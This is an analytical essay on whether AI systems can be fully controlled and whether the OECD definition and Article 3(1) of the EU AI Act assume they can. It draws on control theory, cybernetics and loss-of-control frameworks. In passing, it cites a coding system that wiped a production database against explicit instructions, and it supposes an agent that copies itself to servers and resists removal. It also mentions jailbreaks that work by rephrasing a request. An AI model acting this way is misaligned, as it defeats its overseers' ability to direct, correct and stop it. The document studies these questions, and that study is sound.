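# Whether artificial intelligence can be fully controlled, and whether definitions of AI systems presuppose that it can

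## The question and its background

Lawmakers and standards bodies that try to govern artificial intelligence (AI) usually begin by saying what an AI system is and what harm it might do. They then require somebody, most often the company that makes or uses the system, to limit the harm. Some critics think that anyone who defines AI systems and lists their risks in order to govern them seems to assume that people can control them, since a list of risks helps only if someone can act on it. The critics doubt this assumption because AI systems act at large scale and do things that nobody predicted. If no one can control these systems, the rules are based on a false belief.

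Some legal scholars partly agree. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study funded by Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe that regulators allocate responsibility on the assumption that firms can predict the risks of their activities and therefore guard against them. AI that acts without human approval weakens both parts of that assumption. They do not conclude that regulation must fail, because in their view regulators can still hold a firm responsible for what its systems do. But the usual ground for doing so, that the firm's staff could foresee and control the risk, may no longer apply.

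Giving up on defining AI would not help much. *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* argues that policymakers should drop the term from their rules and target the specific risks they want to reduce. That might solve the problem of vague definitions, but if the definitions assume that AI can be fully controlled, as critics contend, the same assumption would remain in the list of risks.

The argument conflates two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether the people who run an AI system can fully control it, meaning that they can direct, correct and stop it in every case. The second is whether the texts that officially define AI assume such control.

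Even if full control of AI is impossible, the definitions may not assume it. A building code for an earthquake zone grades the shaking and lists what each grade does to masonry, but its drafters assumed that engineers could control buildings, not earthquakes. The comparison is imperfect because AI systems, unlike earthquakes, are manufactured and sold. If the definitions do assume control, the assumption might be true, as it mostly is when aviation law assumes that pilots can steer. The drafters might also have assumed much less than full control, perhaps only that a company can withdraw a faulty product. The critics are right only if the definitions assume a degree of control that people cannot have.

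### How developers train a model

A programmer writes a conventional program line by line, and when it goes wrong she can usually find the line at fault. Developers make the leading AI models by a different method, deep learning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for policymakers. A model is a network of simple processing units in layers. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and, where the output is wrong, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds the network can translate a sentence or write computer code, although nobody wrote rules for doing either.

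Most of the computing goes into pre-training, when developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check as correct. Finally, they join the model to other software, such as a chat window, content filters and a connection to the web, to form the AI system that customers use.

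People who build a model this way choose the data and the measure of success, but they do not choose what the network learns from them and have trouble finding out. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons. The measure of success only partly matches what the developers want. For example, they may train a model to predict the next word when their aim is a helpful and accurate product. Safety training may not carry over to unusual inputs, so a model that refuses a harmful request will sometimes comply when the user puts it in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data. Researchers also cannot simply read what a model has learned, because it is stored across great numbers of weights at once and the techniques for interpreting them remain unreliable.

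That leaves testing, which samples behaviour without explaining it. In one experiment reported by Bengio and colleagues, researchers further trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

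Developers can, however, measure how often a model fails at a given kind of task, and Bengio and colleagues judge that systems are on the whole becoming more reliable. But developers cannot yet give a well-supported figure for how rarely a particular failure will happen, which engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to provide.

### Agents and the senses of "large scale"

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and choosing its own next action, whereas a chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. Developers build an agent by connecting a model to, for example, a web browser, a memory and a computer where it can run commands. They add code that returns the result of each action to the model so that it can choose the next. A user might ask an agent to find out why a program crashes. The agent reads the code, runs it, guesses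 the cause, edits a file and tries again, perhaps for hours, and the user may see only the final result.

Reed and colleagues argue that the legal difficulty comes from how the user and the agent divide the work. The user sets the goal, which they call goal autonomy, and the agent chooses the means, which they call solution autonomy. The agent may change its means as it learns more, enlist other AI systems, and act directly on the outside world, for instance by making a payment. Reed and colleagues attribute the unpredictability to solution autonomy. Firms have always answered for employees, who also choose their own means, but Reed and colleagues consider an agent harder to predict because it does not reach decisions as a person does. The division between goals and means is probably less clear than they suggest, since a long task requires the agent to set many smaller goals of its own. If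 training captures only part of what developers want, a model may also work towards things that no user asked for.

Critics of AI rules often say that AI systems act "at large scale", which can mean many copies, many interactions or high speed. Each creates a different problem for whoever is in charge of the systems.

A finished AI model is in effect a file, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. A flaw in the file appears in every copy, whereas a thousand human clerks would make different mistakes. The company can also correct all its copies by replacing the file. But if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, other people can copy and alter the model, and the company can't correct their versions.

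The number of interactions matters because even a rare fault will occur often if there are enough of them. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, report that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems each week. If each person had one conversation a week, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would appear about 700 times a week. Testers cannot try that many cases beforehand or predict every use that people will find.

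An AI system may act too quickly for a supervisor to follow what is happening and intervene in time. This worry is much older than today's technology.

### Wiener, Bostrom and Yampolskiy

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published a warning titled *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science* in May 1960. He entirely rejected a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with a machine they have made.

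Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. It recorded past games and periodically adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces, based on what had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. That seems too strong for checkers, since the programmer could no longer foresee the moves or win the game but could still turn the machine off.

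Wiener's better argument is that an owner can switch off a machine in time only if he knows that the time has come. He compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. A manufacturer who sets a bottle factory to maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he feared that they would understand it too late. If a machine works so fast that nobody can interfere once it has started, he wrote, its owners need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

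This claim is about timing, so an owner could address the problem by slowing the machine down or using a second machine to watch it. Wiener was more pessimistic about the long run. He thought the wish for a servant both completely intelligent and completely obedient was contradictory, and he expected machines to resemble the clever Greek slave who managed his less intelligent Roman master.

His two pieces of advice, to keep the means of interfering and to get the purpose right, correspond to capability control and motivational control, a division that later writers take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Capability control limits what a system can do, through methods such as confining it to a restricted environment, fitting a shut-off mechanism and setting trip wires. Motivational control shapes the system's goals so that it would do no harm even without those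 limits. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sets out the division in Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI* and adds that capability control is at best a temporary measure. He is referring to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, which might find a way around any barrier people could design. His judgement does not necessarily apply to weaker systems.

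Yampolskiy's main complaint in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is that all research in his own field, AI safety, assumes that the problem of controlling highly capable machines can be solved. He found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that it is solvable in principle. Computer scientists, he says, normally check that a problem does not belong to a known class of unsolvable ones before spending resources on it. Critics of AI law similarly accuse legislators of assuming without proof that AI can be controlled.

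Yampolskiy also quotes at length a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky pointed out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single working example would refute. People who say "impossible" often mean only that they cannot see how to do it. Yampolskiy accepts the point and sets out to argue for impossibility in the strict, mathematical sense.

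The complaint is partly fair, but the lack of a proof that the problem can be solved is a reason to investigate, not evidence that it can't be. Much also depends on which problem Yampolskiy means. He deliberately takes the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who solved it could handle the easier ones. But the easier cases may be solvable even if the hardest is not, and he grants this when he calls a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe fully controllable. Present-day agents lie somewhere between that program and the self-improving superintelligence. Yampolskiy also sets a high standard, since he accepts that people can make AI safer but denies that they can make it completely safe.

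### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need for it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that at the start of 2026, the best model METR had measured succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take an expert around five hours. About ten weeks later, its successor reached about twelve hours, with a wide margin of error. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

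These are mostly tasks whose results a computer can check, and agents do less well elsewhere. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The gap widens when agents must be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolation from METR's tests with OpenAI's data on its own work, both at 80% success. The extrapolation gave tasks of 26.7 hours, 133 times the roughly twelve minutes that OpenAI's data supported. Companies are using agents anyway, and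 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safety practices around them as immature.

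## What it means to control a system

Whether companies can control such agents depends partly on what "control" means, which varies between fields. Control engineers want to know whether their inputs can bring a system into any condition they choose. Cyberneticians want to know whether a regulator, such as a thermostat or a pilot, has enough different responses to cope with its surroundings. Writers on AI often mean something closer to obedience, or just good behaviour. "Fully controlled" means something different in each case, so a critic who denies that anyone can fully control AI and a lawmaker who takes some control for granted may not disagree.

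### Reaching any state

In engineering, a system's state is a list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines everything the system will do. For a car on a straight road, the state might be its position and speed. A system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs will take it from the first to the second in a finite time. The engineer Rudolf Kalman published a test for controllability in linear systems around 1960. In a linear system, doubling an input doubles its effect, and the effects of separate inputs add up.

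Suppose that time passes in steps and that the state changes by the rule

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, and u(t) is the input that the engineer chooses. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, and B describes how the input acts on it. After two steps the state is A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1). The starting state determines the first term, so the engineer can only choose u(0) and u(1), which move the state along the directions AB and B.

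To apply Kalman's test to a state of n numbers, the engineer sets B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side and counts the independent columns. This count, called the rank, is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a combination of the others. If the rank is n, she can reach every state, but if it is lower, some states stay out of reach however many steps she takes, because steps after the nth add no new directions.

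Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the first of which doubles at each step while the second triples, so that A = diag(2, 3). If the input acts on only the first number, then B = (1, 0) and AB = (2, 0), which points the same way as B, so the rank is 1. The second number goes on tripling whatever the engineer does. If the input acts equally on both numbers, then B = (1, 1) and AB = (2, 3), so the rank is 2 and she can reach every state. For example, she can bring the system from (1, 1) to (0, 0) by applying an input of −5, which gives (−3, −2), and then an input of 6.

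A single input can therefore steer two quantities, but only because they grow at different rates. If both numbers doubled, AB would be (2, 2) and the rank would be 1 again. The engineer would then have no influence over the gap between the two numbers, which would double at every step. So counting the inputs is not enough to tell whether a system can be controlled.

In some ways this is more than people usually want from control. An engineer rarely needs to reach every state, and she may not mind being unable to influence part of a system if that part shrinks to zero by itself. With B = (1, 0), the system would still fail the test if the second number halved at each step, but the failure would be harmless. Engineers call such a system stabilisable.

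In other ways it is less, because a controllable system may not stay in the state it has reached, and the test puts no limit on the size of the inputs. Suppose that in the controllable example the engineer cannot push harder than 1 in either direction. Once the tripling number exceeds one half, each step adds more than she can subtract, so she can never bring it back down. The system passes Kalman's test, but she still loses control of it if she acts too late, which is Wiener's point about timing.

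The test also needs a known model, because the rank is computed from A and B. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as an obstacle to applying control theory to AI. Control theory methods start from an explicit mathematical description, such as a set of differential equations, but a neural network represents what it has learned only implicitly. Shared terms can also cause confusion. Control engineers use "stability" for a property of a system that changes over time, while some AI researchers use it to mean that a model still works when the data change.

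Ullrich and colleagues consider the obstacle only partial. Some engineers already add a predictive safety filter, which uses an explicit model to check a learned controller's actions. Others switch to a conventional system when the AI crosses a safety threshold. This second method works for more kinds of AI but limits what the AI can do.

Although the network's equations are "implicit", the developers in one sense know them exactly, because they have every weight. But they have no equations for the users, web pages and other programs that an agent deals with, so there is no A or B to put into the test for an agent at work in the world. Nobody knows how to write "harmless" as a set of values of the state, either.

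### Having enough responses

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and an early cybernetician, wanted to know how much any regulator can achieve, whatever its construction. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he treats regulation as a game. The disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator sees which row it is and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. Here is one of his games:

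| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator can always produce outcome a by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could force b or c just as easily. Ashby calls this "complete control of the outcome".

If a table has 12 disturbances and only 3 responses, and no outcome appears twice in the same column, each outcome appears at most three times. The regulator can therefore use each outcome against at most three disturbances, so it must accept at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes to deal with all twelve. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. If we measure variety by logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. In the example, this minimum is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

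By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator that must hold the outcome constant needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It concerns how one can fill in a table showing the outcome of each response to each disturbance, so no future invention will overturn it.

The law has conditions, and they matter a lot for AI. Critics of AI rules would be relying on those conditions if they used the law to argue that a handful of supervisors with a few possible responses can't get the results they want from a system that may do millions of different things.

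The bound of r/c holds only if different disturbances met with the same response always produce different outcomes. Ashby left out tables without this property because they make the regulator's game too easy, but such cases are common. A tortoise's shell, for example, turns many kinds of bite and blow into the same negligible disturbance. If each outcome appears four times in a column, 12 disturbances and 3 responses may leave a single outcome, since 12/(4 × 3) = 1. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, calls this effect buffering and subtracts it from the bound as a constant.

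A company can buffer an agent by withholding permissions. If the agent has no access to a bank account, all its possible plans for spending money have the same outcome. An off switch is the extreme case, a column in which every entry is "stopped". If the switch works, a supervisor can force that outcome with a single response, whatever the agent is doing, but the agent then does no useful work.

The regulator must also detect the disturbance before it responds. Ashby held that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to take in and pass on information. A supervisor who reads one in a thousand of an agent's actions cannot fit her responses to the rest, however many responses she can choose from.

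Even when all its conditions hold, the law sets only a minimum number of outcomes. The regulator may not be able to reach that minimum, and the remaining outcomes may not be bad. A water bath, for example, still works well when its temperature varies within narrow limits. So the law is a strong reason to doubt that a small team could get exactly the result they want from a versatile agent in every case, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could prevent seriously bad outcomes.

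### Setting and getting goals

Neither definition fits a teacher who controls a class or a party that controls a government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers one meant to fit such cases, and criticizes people who write about losing control of AI for seldom explaining what control is. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun would come up anyway, and a lottery winner does not control the lottery, because she could not win reliably.

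Control in this sense has four aspects, and an office heating system meant to keep rooms within 2°C of 20°C illustrates most of them. Somebody has to set the goal and change it when circumstances change, because a thermostat does not do this for itself. The system needs a working control loop, in which it senses the temperature, decides what to do, acts, and senses again. It also needs requisite variety, so the heater must be strong enough for a blizzard and the thermostat must take readings often enough to keep up with changes in temperature. Chin and colleagues distinguish here between what a system can do and what it will do, since a powerful heater does not help if its settings never let it run at full power.

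The remaining aspect is goal alignment, which matters when parts of the system have their own goals. A delivery company depends on its drivers but cannot set their goals, so it uses routes, rules and bonuses to bring those goals close enough to its own. This alignment is needed only for goals that affect deliveries, and not for a driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings.

Alignment and variety often conflict. A driver with wide discretion can find a way round a closed road, but he also has more ways to do something the company would not want. The same is true of an agent that chooses its own means. Restricting the agent more tightly makes it safer, but usually also less able to deal with the unexpected, and that ability may have been the company's reason for using an agent.

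Chin and colleagues also conclude that control comes in levels, because goals do. The company decides which parcels go where and the driver decides how to steer. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep. They further conclude that losing control at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. When Air Canada's chatbot gave customers discounts against company policy, the airline lost some control of its discounts but not of its aircraft. Sometimes giving up control at a low level helps to keep it at a higher one, as when managers let skilled staff find their own solutions.

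Control is also relative to a controller. One group may control a situation in which another has lost control, so it makes little sense to ask whether "we" control AI without saying who "we" refers to and what that group is trying to achieve. The developer of a model, a firm that uses it and a government that regulates both could each give a different answer.

On this account, nobody has absolute control of anything. No goal is certain, no control loop is perfect, no system has a response to every possible disturbance, and anyone who relies on other people or systems hands some control to them. This applies to thermostats as well as AI, so "nobody can fully control AI" is true but not very informative. Critics who want to use it against AI rules have to show that AI is harder to control than other things governments regulate.

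Some writers would reject the whole approach. Edward Lee has claimed that people never had control of AI in the first place. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can disturb a political or social system but never control it. The reply to Watson and Brezovec is that the methods they recommend instead, such as watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, are much the same as what Chin and colleagues call control. This reply seems right, because if "control" meant only perfect command, the word could not distinguish a government that can steer its economy a little from one that cannot steer it at all.

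However, the definition concerns what people can achieve, so it separates people's control of their own affairs from their control of AI systems. A court could lose control of its proceedings because of too much fabricated evidence, even if no AI system had gained control of them. A firm might meet all its goals with an agent that it could not stop. A law that requires a company to be able to stop its product therefore needs the narrower idea of control of a system, meaning the ability to direct, correct and stop it. Chin and colleagues also let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "reliably", so two people could agree on how often an agent fails and still disagree on whether anybody controls it.

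### A car that hears the word "stop"

Writers on AI tend to discuss control of the system itself, but they disagree on what the system should do. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects more than thirty published definitions of the AI control problem and related terms. Some of them, such as "an AI that produces good outcomes when you run it", do not require anyone to be able to give the system an order. The paper also distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

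Under explicit control, a car whose passenger orders it to stop does so at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, where Yampolskiy says the AI is in control, the car doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that he would benefit from a workout.

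It is unclear which of these would count as full control. The explicit car is the most obedient, but it may get its passenger killed. The aligned car usually serves him better, but if he asked it to stop because he smelled smoke, driving ten minutes to a rest stop would be the wrong response. Full control would require both the aligned car's judgement and the explicit car's obedience, and these conflict whenever the car misinterprets what its passenger wants.

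Yampolskiy uses this conflict in his argument that full control of advanced AI is impossible. Designers of ordinary machines can partly avoid it by making the machine treat some commands more strictly than others. A factory machine can have both a normal stop, which finishes the current operation, and a red emergency button, which interrupts it. The car could interpret a spoken request sensibly and obey the button literally. The passenger would still have to judge when he needs the button.

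*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts the four types and defines loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, which happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. But prediction and steering are different abilities. A passenger in a self-driving car may not know which rest stop it will choose and still be able to make it stop. If losing either ability is enough, many systems that people routinely switch off are already out of control.

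### When control is lost

Official definitions of loss of control differ mainly in whether people can get control back. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". It explicitly distinguishes these scenarios from the unwanted behaviour of present-day systems.

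The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a much lower threshold for loss of control. The code is for companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and it lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must assess. It describes the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the word "or", a company that can shut a model down whenever it likes but cannot get it to follow instructions reliably has lost control under the code.

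Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the gap with a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. That would arguably count as loss of control under the code, but not under the safety report, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues were using the report's 2025 edition, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and they noted that this left unclear whether a very difficult recovery counted. The 2026 wording makes clear that an extremely costly recovery is enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) organises emergency plans by whether recovery is costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the 2025 report's phrase.

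Other definitions of loss of control are broader still. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would include a system operating beyond the scope its designers intended, which could cover an ordinary software fault. Older industries use the term no more consistently. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, which a pilot may correct within seconds.

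People can also lose control of an AI system without any resistance from it. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control passive when people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their own control weakens, and active when AI systems undermine the people in charge. In their analysis, active loss requires that a system be able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Unpredictable behaviour alone would not be enough, but the critics move rather quickly from the claim that nobody can predict AI systems to the claim that nobody can control them.

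Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They place the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, the inflation-adjusted value of a figure the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events.

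They reached these degrees by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost. They meant to plot these by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm would be to interrupt, but they used the same cost estimate for both. The graph therefore does not distinguish a huge, brief disaster from a smaller one that is hard to stop. Even the least costly scenario, at about $30 billion, is too severe to be a deviation, the degree to which most incidents so far would presumably belong.

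More seriously, cost is a poor measure of control. One agent might do $2 billion of damage in an hour and then stop on command, while another might copy itself to a few forgotten servers, do no harm and resist every attempt to remove it. The first is worse by cost, but its operator is better able to direct, correct and stop it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology that comes closer to measuring this ability. Under that definition, an operator has lost control when a system strays so far from its authorised limits that the operator can neither prevent unwanted outcomes nor return the system to an earlier safe state.

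### How much control is desirable

During the 2010s, participants in United Nations debates on autonomous weapons began to call for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and appreciate their moral responsibility for what it does.

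This standard is weaker than full control. It does not require anyone to steer the system from moment to moment or predict each of its actions, and an occasional failure does not show that control was missing. The implicit car meets the tracking condition because it takes the traffic into account, while the explicit car does not meet it, even though it follows the order more exactly.

However, the standard requires more than having a person make the final decision. An officer who approves every target on a screen without understanding how the system selects them does make the final decision, but still fails the tracing condition. Tracing is probably the harder condition to meet for trained systems, because if the developers are unsure what a model has learned, it is not clear who understands it well enough.

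Others doubt that more control is always better. According to Chin and colleagues, Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that control can be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile, and that its value also varies. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people is not, and slavery is the clearest example. Some forms of control over AI might therefore be bad. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable.

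The comparison with slavery has force only if AI systems are, or become, enough like people, so Nyholm's doubt is weak for a program that sorts invoices. Yampolskiy gives a more ordinary reason to hesitate. People issue contradictory and malicious orders, and a system under the complete control of a malicious person is dangerous because it obeys. Both points are reasons to care who has control and what they may do with it, but neither is a reason to do without the ability to stop a system.

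### From full control to none

Control of a system ranges from full to none, and the five degrees below are rough divisions of that range. The same system may belong in different rows for different people or tasks.

| Degree | What people can do | How it compares with the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The system always does what they want, and they can always correct or stop it. | Chin and colleagues hold that nobody has absolute control of anything. |
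| Reliable control | The system fails at a rate they know and accept, and they can correct or stop it when it does. | It is not loss of control under the EU code, since they can still reliably direct, modify and shut down the system. |
| Weakened control | They cannot reliably direct the system, but they can stop it and repair the harm at modest cost. | It is loss of control under the EU code and, for Stix and colleagues, a deviation. |
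| Recoverable loss | They cannot direct or stop the system for a time, and regaining control is extremely costly. | It is loss of control for Bengio and colleagues too. Stix and colleagues call it bounded. |
| No control | Nobody can direct, correct or stop the system, and nobody can regain control. | All of them count it as loss of control. For Stix and colleagues it is strict only if the harm is also as severe as possible. |

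## How official texts define an AI system

Lawmakers seldom state which of these degrees of control they mean when they define an AI system. Many borrow their definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, whose members adopted AI principles in May 2019. The 2019 wording defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives", with varying levels of autonomy.

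In November 2023 the member countries removed "human-defined" from the definition. An AI system is now defined as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. Under the definition, AI systems also vary in their autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment".

### Why the OECD dropped "human-defined"

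Authors writing for the OECD attributed the deletion of "human-defined" to a scientific consensus that a system can have objectives no developer wrote into it. This is a narrower claim than saying that people no longer set the goals of AI systems. A self-driving system may follow traffic rules without containing any trace of their aim, which is to protect lives. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. Under the old wording, a company could have argued that such a model had no human-defined objectives and so was not an AI system.

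In March 2024 the OECD (2024) followed with an explanatory memorandum and a post, *What is AI?*, that gives its main points. The memorandum sorts objectives into four kinds, which can overlap in one system. A developer may write the objective directly into the system, as when a game-playing program maximises its score. The objective may be implicit in rules, as when a driving system contains the rule that it must stop at a red light but not the reason, which the designer knows. It may be implicit in training data, as when a large language model learns to imitate how people write. Or nobody may fully know it in advance, as when a recommender system gradually works out what a user likes.

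Developers know less about a system's objectives further down this list. Someone who writes a score into a game program knows exactly what the program should maximise, but the memorandum says that when a system is trained on data, the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".

The OECD memorandum nevertheless maintains that a system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began its development, even when those objectives are implicit. That person may not know what objectives the system will end up with. The memorandum also says that some systems develop sub-objectives of their own and sometimes set objectives for other systems, so tracing an objective back to a human may involve several machines. The OECD deliberately left liability out of the definition because it holds that responsibility for AI systems and their harms "ultimately rests with humans"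 and that each country can decide how to assign it. Neither the claim about objectives nor the one about responsibility establishes how far people can control the systems they create.

The definition includes adaptiveness because some systems keep changing after release, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice. *What is AI?* argues, in a view that is not necessarily the OECD's, that later adaptation may invalidate the assurances about safety and performance that a developer gave at release. To give a lasting assurance, the developer would have to cover every future version of the system under every possible sequence of data, which is much harder than vouching for a system that stays the same. Automated tests during adaptation would help to some extent, for instance by catching a bias that develops in a system certified as fair. This problem affects only systems that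 keep learning, though a model with fixed weights may still receive inputs that nobody tested.

### Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act

EU lawmakers wanted to stay close to international work, and Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, follows the OECD's revised definition almost word for word. The Commission's 2021 proposal referred to human-defined objectives, but the adopted text does not. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a survey of such definitions, incorrectly reports that the Act does, citing a 2024 article.

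The lawmakers also kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had removed because readers might think that a single system's autonomy could change over time. That unintended reading is fairly accurate for an agent whose user can grant and withdraw permissions.

The readings in the table come from the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued in July 2025. A system need not show all seven elements during both development and use.

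| Words of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | The system computes. Quantum computers count, and so do biological systems that can compute. |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | The system has some independence from human involvement. This element is necessary. |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | The system may learn while in use, but need not. |
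| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | The developer encoded the goals, or an observer can deduce them from the system's behaviour or assumptions. |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Developers built the system with machine learning, or it reasons from knowledge that people encoded. This element is necessary too. |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | These are the broad kinds of output. A recommendation that takes effect automatically becomes a decision. |
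| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The outputs affect objects, such as a robot arm, or digital spaces and data. |

The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it. For example, an AI office assistant's objective may be to answer questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks.

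Adaptiveness is optional and most software has some objective and some effect, so it is mainly autonomy and inference that distinguish AI systems from other software. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It may soon have to, because EU Law Radar reports that a court in Sofia has asked it whether the Act's high-risk category includes a program that an expert witness used for a report and that "generates automated outcomes".

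### Autonomy as independence from people

Recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's articles, equates autonomy with "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and a capability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission treats this as a scale, from systems whose every function a person operates by hand to systems that work with no human involvement. Only fully manual systems fall outside the definition. A system still has enough autonomy if a person types in every input, provided that nobody controls the output by hand or specifies it exactly. The Commission had given the same account in its February 2025 draft.

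The Commission's scale of autonomy measures how much people take part while a system runs, not whether they could step in. A dishwasher washes without human intervention, but its owner can still open the door. If the door jammed, she would have less control of the machine, but it would be no more autonomous in the Commission's sense. The Commission's examples concern systems that do not need people to intervene, although "without human intervention" could also describe a system that prevents them from doing so. One example is an expert system that produces a recommendation from what a user has typed. The Commission then advises providers to take a system's level of autonomy into account when they design oversight for it.

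Poretschkin (2026) observes in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* that autonomy in this sense is close to automation, and that conventional software would have it too. Computer scientists often use "autonomy" more narrowly to mean the extent to which an agent relies on what it perceives and learns rather than on knowledge its designer supplied.

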